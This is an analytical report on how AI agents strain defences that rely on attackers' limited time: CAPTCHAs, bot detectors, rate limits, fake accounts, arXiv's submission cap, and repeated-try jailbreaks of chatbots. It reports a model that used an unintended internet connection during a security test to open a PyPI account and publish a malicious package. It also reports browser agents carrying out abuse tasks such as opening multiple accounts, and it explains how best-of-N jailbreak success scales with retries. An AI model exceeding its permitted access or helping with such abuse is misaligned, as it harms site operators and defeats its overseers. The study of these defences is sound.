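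Harder puzzles lowered scores more than clutter did. Five types had harder versions, with tighter tolerances or more confusing images. On those five, Opus 4.6 dropped from 98% to 62% and GPT-5.4 from 79% to 37%. Clicking icons in order was difficult here, as it had been for the 2025 models. Sliders and jigsaws also require exact positioning, which Wang and colleagues had thought was a structural weakness of the models, but Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the standard ones. The two studies used different puzzles, but the result suggests that this weakness is shrinking.

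Song and colleagues conclude that agents are still too brittle to stand in reliably for people on protected sites. This brittleness is a problem for someone who wants an agent to book a train, but much less of a problem for an attacker, who can try again.

### One model stuck, and many unnoticed

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, had struggled with a CAPTCHA on the open internet. The report assessed incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise and had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, which required an account.

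*AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the CAPTCHA on the sign-up page stumped the model. The transcript of the model's reasoning is 1,022 pages long. Hundreds of those pages are about the CAPTCHA, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026). The model read a distorted-text test easily but got stuck on hCaptcha picture puzzles that asked for the odd one out. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a description of one such attempt, in which the model went over the same images repeatedly, doubting each conclusion, until the challenge expired.

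Mythos 5 did get its account, though press coverage emphasized the struggle. It published three versions of the package, and PyPI took it down within an hour, after 15 outside systems had installed it. The CAPTCHA made signing up laborious, as its designers intended. Hundreds of pages of reasoning per account would be too expensive for a spammer who needs thousands of accounts, but Mythos 5 needed only one.

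A benchmark published the following month seems to show the opposite. In it, Roundtable, which sells a detector called Proof of Human, tested whether rival products could recognise automated visitors. hCaptcha and Turnstile missed most of the AI agents. reCAPTCHA v3 caught most of the agents but missed a disguised scripted bot, a conventional program that follows fixed instructions.

hCaptcha held up one of the strongest models and, a month later, failed to detect most agents. These results are compatible because the incident tested whether a model could solve a puzzle, while the benchmark tested whether a detector could identify the type of visitor. If the background check misclassifies an agent as a person, a site that shows puzzles only to suspicious visitors may never show it one. A site's protection therefore depends on its settings as well as the difficulty of its puzzles.

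Neither piece of evidence settles the matter. The Mythos 5 incident was a single run by a single model, and Proof of Human was grading its competitors. hCaptcha (2026) maintained in February that CAPTCHAs still work because they raise attackers' costs, but it also has an interest, since it sells them. Models have also advanced since then. Schneier mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, but adds that it is hard to know what to believe. One of his readers replied that he couldn't get past level 4, which asks the player to pick out the vegetables.

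### Judging the visitor instead of the answer

Once software can solve a puzzle, or an attacker can buy the solution for a cent or two, a correct answer is weak evidence that the visitor is human. Detection companies have therefore started examining how visitors behave. Roundtable accepts that AI models easily recognise traffic lights, but argues that sites can detect differences in how models and people do the task.

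The last column of the table supports this best, because Song and colleagues used their own checks rather than a commercial detector. These tested whether the agent had really used the page, whether its clicks and drags looked plausible, and whether each change to the puzzle followed from a permitted move. On the eight CAPTCHA types with such checks, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, GPT-5.4 from 66% to 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71% to 45%. Opus 4.6 put the scrambled tiles in the right order almost every time on clean pages, but its record of moves never passed the checks.

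That is a large effect, but a success rate of 24% still becomes 56% over three independent tries, so the site also has to keep a record of a suspicious visitor after the first failure. Agents can also change how they behave, so movements that give them away this year may not do so next year. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs learned to imitate human interaction well enough to pass behavioural tests. hCaptcha complains that some companies selling browser agents try to evade detection in the same ways as malicious operators.

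Published detection rates vary so much that it is hard to say how well commercial products work. In an earlier comparison, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, five background detectors, including the company's own, caught between 33% and 87% of automated visitors. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test by another vendor, Resemble AI, in which six existing tools did far worse, while Resemble's new product caught at least 98.8%. Results for the same product have also varied. reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's Operator agent in Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, but caught most agents in the October 2026 benchmark. Google may have improved its product, or the agents may have been easier to spot.

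Rijo points out that Resemble didn't publish its sample size or the rate at which its product wrongly flags people as agents. The second omission is more serious, because a tool that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of agents.

Many websites have little protection of any kind. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten automated test visitors to 21,491 popular sites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let in all ten. Some of those sites may have had no reason to block a harmless visitor. Automated visits to login pages are more worrying because the visitor may be trying stolen passwords, and AI requests to those pages rose eightfold in six months.

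### False alarms and surveillance

Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people, because people still greatly outnumber agents on most sites. Suppose 1% of a site's million visits come from agents, and its detector catches 98.8% of those visits but wrongly flags 1% of human visits (both 1% figures are invented). The detector would flag 9,880 agent visits and 9,900 human visits, so just over half of the visits it flagged would be human.

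These mistakes will affect disabled people more, because behavioural detectors compare each visitor with what is usual, and disabled people often use computers in unusual ways. A blind person with a screen reader moves around a page with the keyboard and may never touch a mouse. Someone who controls a computer by voice or with a single switch produces clicks with no hand movement before them, and a tremor changes both typing and pointing. A detector trained on data from too few such visitors may misclassify them as programs.

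Puzzles also exclude disabled people, and more obviously. A blind visitor can't pick out traffic lights, and a short time limit, which seems to have hampered Mythos 5, also hampers anyone who reads or moves slowly. A background check that works is therefore an improvement for many disabled visitors. But someone who fails a puzzle knows it and can ask for another, while someone who gets a low score from a background check may see only that a payment won't go through, and have no way of knowing what to do differently.

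A site that judges visitors by their behaviour also has to record everyone's behaviour, because it doesn't yet know which visitors are agents. This takes more data than an image grid, which needed only a record of the squares the visitor clicked. According to Roundtable, Google claims that reCAPTCHA v3 analyses mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history. Roundtable promotes its own product as working invisibly and continuously, so that it observes people throughout a visit instead of testing them once at the start. The loss of privacy depends on what a company collects and how long it keeps the data. hCaptcha says that its service can run without personally identifying information.

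An automated visitor may also now be a customer. Google announced an agent for its Chrome browser in September 2025, and it reached paying subscribers in the United States the following January. In February 2026 hCaptcha judged that real people still made only minimal use of browser agents. By November, Worley (2026), in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*, reported that legitimate shoppers with agents increasingly set off anti-bot systems. Worley is chief product officer at SEON, a fraud-prevention company that stands to gain if shops replace those systems, and he gives no count of the shoppers affected. But the problem follows from how these systems work. If a blind customer asks an agent to buy her a train ticket because the booking page doesn't work with her screen reader, even a perfectly accurate detector will turn her away, because her agent is a program. To serve her and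 still stop a ticket tout, the site's operator needs to know whom the agent is acting for. Proof of personhood and new browser-based protocols aim to establish this.

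## Do rate limits hold when one operator can run many accounts?

A rate limit gives every visitor, human or not, a certain number of attempts, so it can work even against an agent that passes every CAPTCHA. The unit the site counts by matters more than the number of attempts it allows. A site can count attempts per account, device, network address or person, and the limit's strength depends on how hard it is for one operator to multiply that unit.

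### Guessing a six-digit code

Suppose an account is protected by a six-digit code and locks after ten wrong guesses. There are a million possible codes, so an attacker who makes ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in. An agent that could guess all night has the same chance as a person who would give up after a minute, because both have to stop at ten.

Now suppose the attacker doesn't care whose account opens. Ten guesses at each of 100,000 accounts make a million guesses, which open one account on average and at least one with a probability of 63%. Each customer's risk is still 1 in 100,000, but the bank should expect to lose an account every time somebody does this. (In practice such a code usually backs up a password, so the attacker would also need a long list of stolen passwords.)

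The current American rule is looser. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the July 2025 guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator, on one account. The service must then disable that authenticator until the owner links it to the account again. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so making 100 guesses on each of 100,000 accounts would open about ten.

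NIST chose a limit of 100 failed attempts as a compromise between the risk of a lucky guess and the nuisance of recovering locked accounts. Agencies may set a lower limit, but that also makes it easier for a stranger to lock an owner out by deliberately entering wrong codes. For a PIN checked by the owner's device, the maximum is ten.

These odds assume random codes. People who choose their own often pick something like 123456, so NIST also requires services to reject common passwords. The list should cover the passwords an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit.

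### Staying under the threshold

An hourly limit on failed attempts is much weaker than a limit on the total. An older security standard, OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, allows up to 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. At that rate, a program could try all one million codes in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, if the code stays the same. Few people would keep guessing for that long. The NIST rule would stop the program after its first 100 failures.

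Even the NIST count can restart. Once the owner logs in, the service should disregard earlier failures, because otherwise typing mistakes would eventually lock people out. An attacker can therefore make 99 guesses, wait for the owner to log in, and make 99 more. If owners log in once a week, this allows about 5,100 guesses a year at each account, enough to open roughly 500 of the 100,000 accounts. No account would reach the threshold, but a service that added up failures across all its accounts would count more than 500 million wrong codes a year.

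Because one operator can run many accounts, *Rate Limiting*, a glossary entry for security staff, recommends counting by network address, address range and device as well as by account. Each extra count affects some innocent people, since students at one university may share a few network addresses and families share phones. NIST advises public services to let several people register the same device, although a service may cap the number.

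AI agents change little about code guessing, because ordinary scripts could keep guessing for long periods well before language models existed. Agents matter more when each attempt has to contain something plausible, such as a refund claim or a complaint. If a company accepts five support requests a day from each account, an agent can send five different ones every day from one account, or 1,825 a year, without exceeding the limit.

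### Why fake identities are hard to rule out

Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one operator runs many accounts that look independent. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network cannot rule out fake identities without a trusted authority to confirm that each participant is distinct. The only exceptions require all participants to have nearly equal amounts of a scarce resource and to be tested at the same time. Douceur was writing about networks of computers that share work or storage, but much of the reasoning also applies to accounts held by people.

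The only evidence a computer has about strangers on a network is the messages they send. If no authority certifies identities, it can test whether they belong to separate computers or rely on other participants to vouch for them. A test might require two identities to solve a hard puzzle each, within a time limit too short for one computer to solve both. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass for ten participants. If the tests happen one after another, the attacker can gain any number of identities by solving one puzzle at a time. With vouching, if any three members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities in can then admit any number.

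A sign-up form is a test of this kind, and new users complete it one at a time. Douceur opens with Judith Donath's remark that some people claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy did limit people, and fairly equally, because nobody has ten times as many hours in the day as anybody else. The assumption of equal resources, though unrealistic for computers, was roughly true of human attention, but it no longer holds if one person can afford a thousand agents.

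Running a trusted authority has its own costs. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that someone has to make sure each participant gets only one identity, which in practice means a manual or in-person check, and has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Digital identity schemes aim to spread that expense over many services.

Many systems instead rely on an outside authority without thinking of it as one. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers by their network addresses, and so depended on whoever assigned the addresses. An unrelated change to the address system could remove the protection. A platform that texts a code to every new user similarly depends on phone companies to keep phone numbers scarce.

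### What a fake account costs

Phone numbers are not very scarce in most countries. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge to receive a verification text for someone else's account on more than 500 platforms. The middle column of the table gives average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column applies these prices to the invented refund shop, where a false claim costs an agent $0.05 and succeeds 1% of the time. It assumes the shop allows three claims per account.

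| Country | One verification | Average cost of a fraudulent refund |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $8 |
| United States | $0.26 | $14 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $113 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $169 |

With no limit per account, each refund cost the agent $5. The limit nearly triples that cost in the United States, but fraud is still profitable on a $50 item unless an account costs more than $1.35. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). That is fair for the first three countries in the table, but in Japan and Australia expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules keep prices much higher. A Japanese shop benefits from the higher prices only if it refuses foreign phone numbers.

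When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, whereas a number on a physical SIM looks like any other customer's. If buyers also had to pay for failures, a 21% success rate would raise the average American price to about $1.24 per working account, still just below the shop's break-even point.

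Accounts that have passed stricter checks are for sale too. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese wholesaler that offers TikTok accounts verified under a real name, and a site that sells Amazon cloud-computing accounts for $30 to $70. A limit per verified person is harder to get around than a limit per phone number, but an operator can still do it by buying verified accounts.

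Besides getting a phone number, the operator has to fill in the sign-up form and use the account convincingly, and an agent can take over this work. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) tested five browser agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Claude's computer-use tool, on 20 abuse scenarios that included opening multiple accounts. By the company's count, the agents completed 81 of the 89 tests that applied to them and kept refusing in only two. Most requests needed no rewording. After a failed login, Atlas tried other email addresses and passwords.

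hCaptcha sells a product that detects such agents, so it gains from an alarming result. It gives no separate figure for opening multiple accounts, and the test is more than a year old. Still, with so few refusals across all the scenarios, it would be unwise for a site to assume that a user's own agent will turn down a request for a second account.

### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

In October 2026, arXiv introduced a cap of two submissions a month. It applies in all fields, alongside a limit of three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count towards the cap (Avasthi, 2026), so authors can't test what moderators will accept without using up part of their allowance.

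Writing for arXiv, Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers. Volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few submitters who went well beyond it, so the effort of writing was arXiv's main rate limit. The new cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

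Gault (2026) reports that arXiv was receiving more thin papers, more "salami" papers (one study split into several), and more dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

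The cap followed several other measures. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. It also began requiring first-time submitters in January to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Until then an academic email address had been enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The endorsement rule matters most for the cap because it makes extra accounts harder to open. One careless or dishonest endorser could still let in many newcomers, but arXiv is a central authority and can act against that endorser.

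Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap. That was 4% more than in September.

A cap on individuals removes only the papers above each person's allowance. If 29,000 people send one paper a month and 1,000 send ten, the total is 39,000. A monthly cap of two papers per person would cut that to 31,000 if the 29,000 kept sending one each. But they could double their output without breaking any rule, and the total would rise to 60,000. October's actual total could have come from as few as 21,076 people sending two papers each.

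Prolific groups can also keep submitting at the same rate. The cap applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to have different members submit. Five co-authors who take turns can send ten papers a month without opening fake accounts. A person working alone can save surplus papers for a quieter month, so the cap limits their long-run output only if they write more than 24 papers a year.

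The October figure shows that the cap did not immediately reverse the growth, but the total might have risen further without it, and one month is too little data to establish a trend. Whether the cap has addressed Dietterich's complaint depends on how moderators' time is now divided among submitters and how long an ordinary paper waits. Both could improve while the total rises, so arXiv would need to publish those figures for anyone to judge.

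Avasthi objects to the principle. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now answer in days questions that used to take months, but the cap limits the amount of science on arXiv to what volunteers have time to handle. This is a real drawback, and it affects productive honest authors as much as spammers, because the cap takes no account of quality. But without the cap, the authors who submit the most papers would determine how the volunteers spend their time.

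The cap also limits the number of papers but not their length. An author who can no longer split a study into four papers has a reason to submit it as one, which is probably better for readers but gives the moderator a longer paper to check. Any limit on the number of submissions has this gap. If Lakenham Primary School had allowed each parent one formal complaint a year, Cassandra Williams would still have spent hours on the four pages about the verruca. A word limit would have helped her, but it would also make things harder for a parent whose complaint is complicated.

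## How much of an AI model's resistance to jailbreaks is a matter of how often someone tries?

Chatbots usually refuse to help with something dangerous, and these refusals work partly because most people give up after getting one. But a program can send the same request thousands of times, and few chatbots limit requests as tightly as arXiv limits submissions, at two a month.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. They also reward it for answering harmless requests, so that it doesn't refuse everything. This training makes harmful answers unlikely, but the model keeps the knowledge needed to write them. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards to obtain an answer the developer wanted the model to withhold.

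A model can refuse a request many times and then comply, because its answers are partly random. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times will probably get an answer at least once, as with the false refund claims that succeeded 1% of the time.

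Most safety tests try each harmful request once or a few times, which underestimates the risk from attackers who automate their attempts, according to Feng, Liu and colleagues (*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, 2026). The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers at least once in N attempts. The usual score is ASR@1. If a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests on the first attempt and 70 of them at least once in 100 attempts, its ASR@1 is 5% and its ASR@100 is 70%.

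In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2025, first released in 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4o on 89% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%, with 10,000 tries per request.

### From one try to ten thousand

A model may answer one harmful request half the time and another once in 100,000 tries. The formula for independent tries gives ASR@N directly only if every request has the same chance p of success per try, so Feng and colleagues' method, called SABER, starts from how p varies between requests.

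They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. The relative frequency of each value of p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

and the average is a/(a + b). When a is small, many requests have a chance of success close to zero.

A request survives N tries with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the share of all requests that survive, average this over the distribution. Multiplying the two expressions gives pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᴺ⁻¹, which has the same form as before with b + N in place of b. The average is therefore the ratio of the areas under the two curves, which works out as

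[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, adding 1 to the number inside Γ multiplies the result by about N, and adding a multiplies it by about Nᵃ. The second bracket is therefore close to N⁻ᵃ, so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N⁻ᵃ

With a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the average single-try success rate is 5%. The first bracket is about 3.04, so the share of requests the model still refuses after N tries is about 3.04/√N. The table compares this model with one that has a 5% chance of answering on each try, whatever the request, and with one whose weaknesses are concentrated in fewer requests (a = 0.1, b = 1.9). The approximation needs a large N, so the figures for ten tries come from the exact expression.

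| Tries per request | Same 5% chance for every request | a = 0.5, b = 9.5 | a = 0.1, b = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97% | 59% |

The usual single-try test would give all three models the same score. After 1,000 tries, the first has answered every request, while the third still refuses about half. The third model's 5% average comes mostly from a few requests that it answers readily, and repeating those gains an attacker nothing new.

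The exponent a determines how much repeated tries help an attacker. Halving the number of requests that the model still resists takes four times as many tries when a = 0.5, and about 1,000 times as many when a = 0.1. Single-try scores can also misrank attacks that will be tried repeatedly. In one test, Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the attack that did worse on the first try was ahead by the 15th.

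### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Running 1,000 tries on every request is expensive, so a tester might run 100, estimate each request's chance of success per try, and use that to calculate the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries would succeed. This method is unreliable for the requests that succeed least often. If a request has a 0.5% chance of success per try, there is a 61% chance that all 100 tries fail and the tester records its chance of success as zero. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is more than 99%.

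SABER instead fits one Beta distribution to the results for all requests together, so it treats a request that fails 100 times as hard rather than impossible. It then uses the fitted parameter a to extend the curve from the measured ASR@100. If 30% of requests still fail after 100 tries and a is 0.5, about 9.5% should still fail after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. Across the twelve combinations, SABER's predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, while the simple method's were off by 12.04. The simple method underestimated the rate in every combination except one, where the attack succeeded on every request. SABER's largest error was predicting 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

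The curve's predictions are accurate enough to make large-scale testing about ten times cheaper. But both models were small and are now old. The tries were also independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the curve predicts.

### The dispute over the curve

In the SABER formula, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded after N attempts falls as a fixed power of N. This decline depends on how many requests have a near-zero chance of success on each attempt, which is hard to measure because those requests almost never succeed.

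In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the Harvard researchers Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue that jailbreak success grows with the number of tries in one of two ways. With no attack or a weak one, the number of requests that have not yet succeeded falls as a power of the number of tries, which they call polynomial growth in success. A strong attack on a weak model adds an exponential term, so that number falls much faster. Polynomial growth requires some requests to have almost no chance of succeeding on any one try. If even the safest request has a 0.1% chance per try, for example, it will succeed at least once in 1,000 tries 63% of the time, and in 5,000 tries 99% of the time. In the researchers' comparison, a stronger OpenAI model kept the polynomial curve under attack, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, did not.

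In September, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputed both the fixed power and the exponential term. Biroli tried each of 400 harmful requests up to 10,000 times. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli attributes this to requests very close to perfectly safe being rarer than a Beta distribution implies.

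On this account, the exponential term may come from the size of the test. After enough tries at a finite list of requests, only the hardest one has yet to succeed. Its chance of success is the same on every try, so the probability that it still hasn't succeeded shrinks by the same proportion each time. When Biroli used longer lists, the change to exponential decline came later.

Biroli's model also predicted better at long range. When it was fitted on up to 100 tries and tested on up to 10,000, its estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of 1.2 on two AI models. The Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other.

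This is good evidence against a fixed exponent for the models tested, but they were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main automated judge was also unreliable. When a person checked a sample from one model, only 14% of the answers the judge had flagged were harmful. The extrapolation was still accurate with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, so the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the success rates.

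Defenders have different reasons to worry about persistence under each of the three accounts. Suppose a model still refuses 10% of requests after 1,000 tries at each. With a fixed exponent of 0.5, it would still refuse about 3% after 10,000, so an attacker would need more and more tries for each further success. With an exponent of 2, it would refuse only 0.1%, and a company that had extrapolated from a small test would have badly underestimated the risk. With exponential decline, it would refuse practically none, and the company would have to stop the attempts or make its weakest refusals much stronger. Biroli's result is therefore a reason to test a long list of requests with as many tries as a real attacker could make.

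Biroli also finds that, when two models are equally hard to jailbreak on average, the one whose difficulty varies more between requests does worse against a few tries and better against many. The third model in the table has a similar advantage at high N. This variation benefits the public only if the requests that are hardest to jailbreak are also the most dangerous.

### What newer models withstand

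Newer models have resisted jailbreaks much better in tests with fewer tries. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, put 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models. The strongest automated attack succeeded on 5.0% of them with Claude Fable 5, 8.5% with Opus 4.8 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst, although it faced a newer attacking model than the other two.

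Most successes came in the first one or two steps, and further steps added little. That would happen if a few requests were easy and the rest very hard. But the strongest attack stopped after three steps, so the result can't rule out a slow rise in successes over thousands of tries.

OpenAI now includes repeated attempts in its own testing. One jailbreak test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model credit only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts, which is ASR@N measured from the defender's side. The card also reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

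If every case were equally vulnerable, an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts would mean a 0.6% chance per attempt, and almost every case would be jailbroken within 1,000. If the successes came from a few weak cases, the rate might hardly rise with more attempts. Results at 15 attempts can't distinguish these possibilities well. The 2024 models' resistance depended largely on how soon the attacker stopped. The newer models clearly resist most quick attacks, but it is less certain how they would fare against a very patient attacker.

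### Defences that expect the attacker to continue

Better refusal training makes each jailbreak attempt less likely to succeed, but it doesn't prevent repeated attempts. Companies therefore add defences outside the model. One is a classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, which can stop a harmful exchange even when the main model has failed to refuse.

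A classifier helps much less if it fails on the same requests as the model, as with the shop's second check on refund claims. Even if its failures are independent of the model's, it only raises the number of attempts an attacker needs. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems.

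Account-level monitoring uses an attacker's persistence as evidence. One question about a pathogen could come from a student, but an account that has sent 300 versions of a refused request is much easier to judge. OpenAI combines refusals and classifiers with later efforts to detect and disrupt malicious users. For Astra, it also made its safeguards better at taking earlier conversations into account, which matters because an attacker can start a new chat for every try. OpenAI refuses more requests with both harmful and legitimate uses when they come from accounts it considers high-risk.

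Banning accounts can stop even an attacker with unlimited patience if each try is much more likely to be detected than to succeed and new accounts are hard to get. But bans can also hurt honest people whose work looks suspicious. A security researcher may have a good reason to ask about the same software flaw dozens of times, and stricter refusals could make the model useless for that work.

An attacker banned by one company can also go to another, so a ban matters little if another company's model is equally capable and cheap to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four companies' models by the estimated cost of an automated search for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal here if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The search cost $58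 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

The account-level measures don't protect a model that people can download. The attacker runs it on their own computer, so there is no account to ban and nobody else sees the attempts. They can also leave out any separate classifier. They may not need to retry at all. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a downloadable model's refusals. The developer can't withdraw or patch copies that people already have.

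Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less harmful knowledge for a jailbreak to extract. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked for downloadable protein models, but that further training might restore what the filtering had removed. It also found that recent downloadable models matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Accounts and classifiers may therefore restrict access to hacking abilities for only months before similar abilities are available without them.

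### Expert hours as a measure

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to develop a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new technique.

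This improvement was narrow. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. By its December report, AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, which suggests that protection depends mainly on how much work the developer puts into it.

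In 2026 tests, cybersecurity safeguards also took hours rather than weeks to break. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

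These hours probably understate how long an outsider would need, because OpenAI helped the testers. In describing its work with AISI on biological safeguards, OpenAI says it gave them unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so that they could examine one part at a time. An outsider might lose several accounts along the way. AISI expects a novice to need far more time than its experts.

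Elapsed time is a much weaker measure of a model's resistance once a program does the searching. A search that takes 1,000 hours on one machine can finish in an hour on 1,000 machines, and neither needs a person present. Expert hours still measure how hard it is to invent a new method, but a program can reuse that method on the next model. FAR.AI's dollar figures are a better measure for automated attacks, although they depend on its own search tool and will fall as tools improve. Expertise also helps attackers, and for some models it increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

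A universal jailbreak is also reusable, so the cost of finding it matters less than the cost per use. One that costs $14,000 to find and works 1,000 times costs $14 per use. If the company patches it after ten uses, each use costs $1,400. Quick patching can therefore raise the cost per use as much as making the model far harder to jailbreak would, but only if the company still controls the model.

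The hours or dollars spent on a jailbreak don't measure how visible the attack was. An expert might spend seven hours thinking and send only 50 messages, which a monitor could easily miss. A cheap automated search might send 100,000, each of which gives the company a chance to notice. Testers could measure visibility by leaving enforcement on and reporting how many attempts they made and accounts they lost for each jailbreak.

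## Which anti-fraud measures depend on the fraudster's time?

A scammer usually has to persuade a person, and until recently that took hours of the scammer's own time. Scammers could email a million people for almost nothing, but they then had to reply to everyone who answered, reassure them and explain how to send the money, and most of those people backed out before paying.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that scam emails are crude because scammers want to avoid wasting time on people who won't pay. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country, although the scammers could have named a less notorious place. Herley argues that the absurd story puts off sceptics before they take up the scammer's time, so the few people who still reply are the most likely to pay.

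### What a fruitless conversation costs

Herley calls a target viable if pursuing that person would end in a payment. Let d be the share of people who are viable, C the cost of pursuing one person, and G the scammer's gain from a viable target after that cost. Pursuing everyone pays only if dG is greater than (1 − d)C, which rearranges to

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, G must be more than 99 times C. The same condition applies to retrying an attack, except that here each try targets a new person.

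Suppose a scammer can send a million people either a polished message or a crude one, and each victim who pays sends $2,000 (the figures are invented).

| | Polished message | Crude message |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 20 | 10 |
| Result if each conversation costs $100 | $60,000 loss | $15,000 profit |
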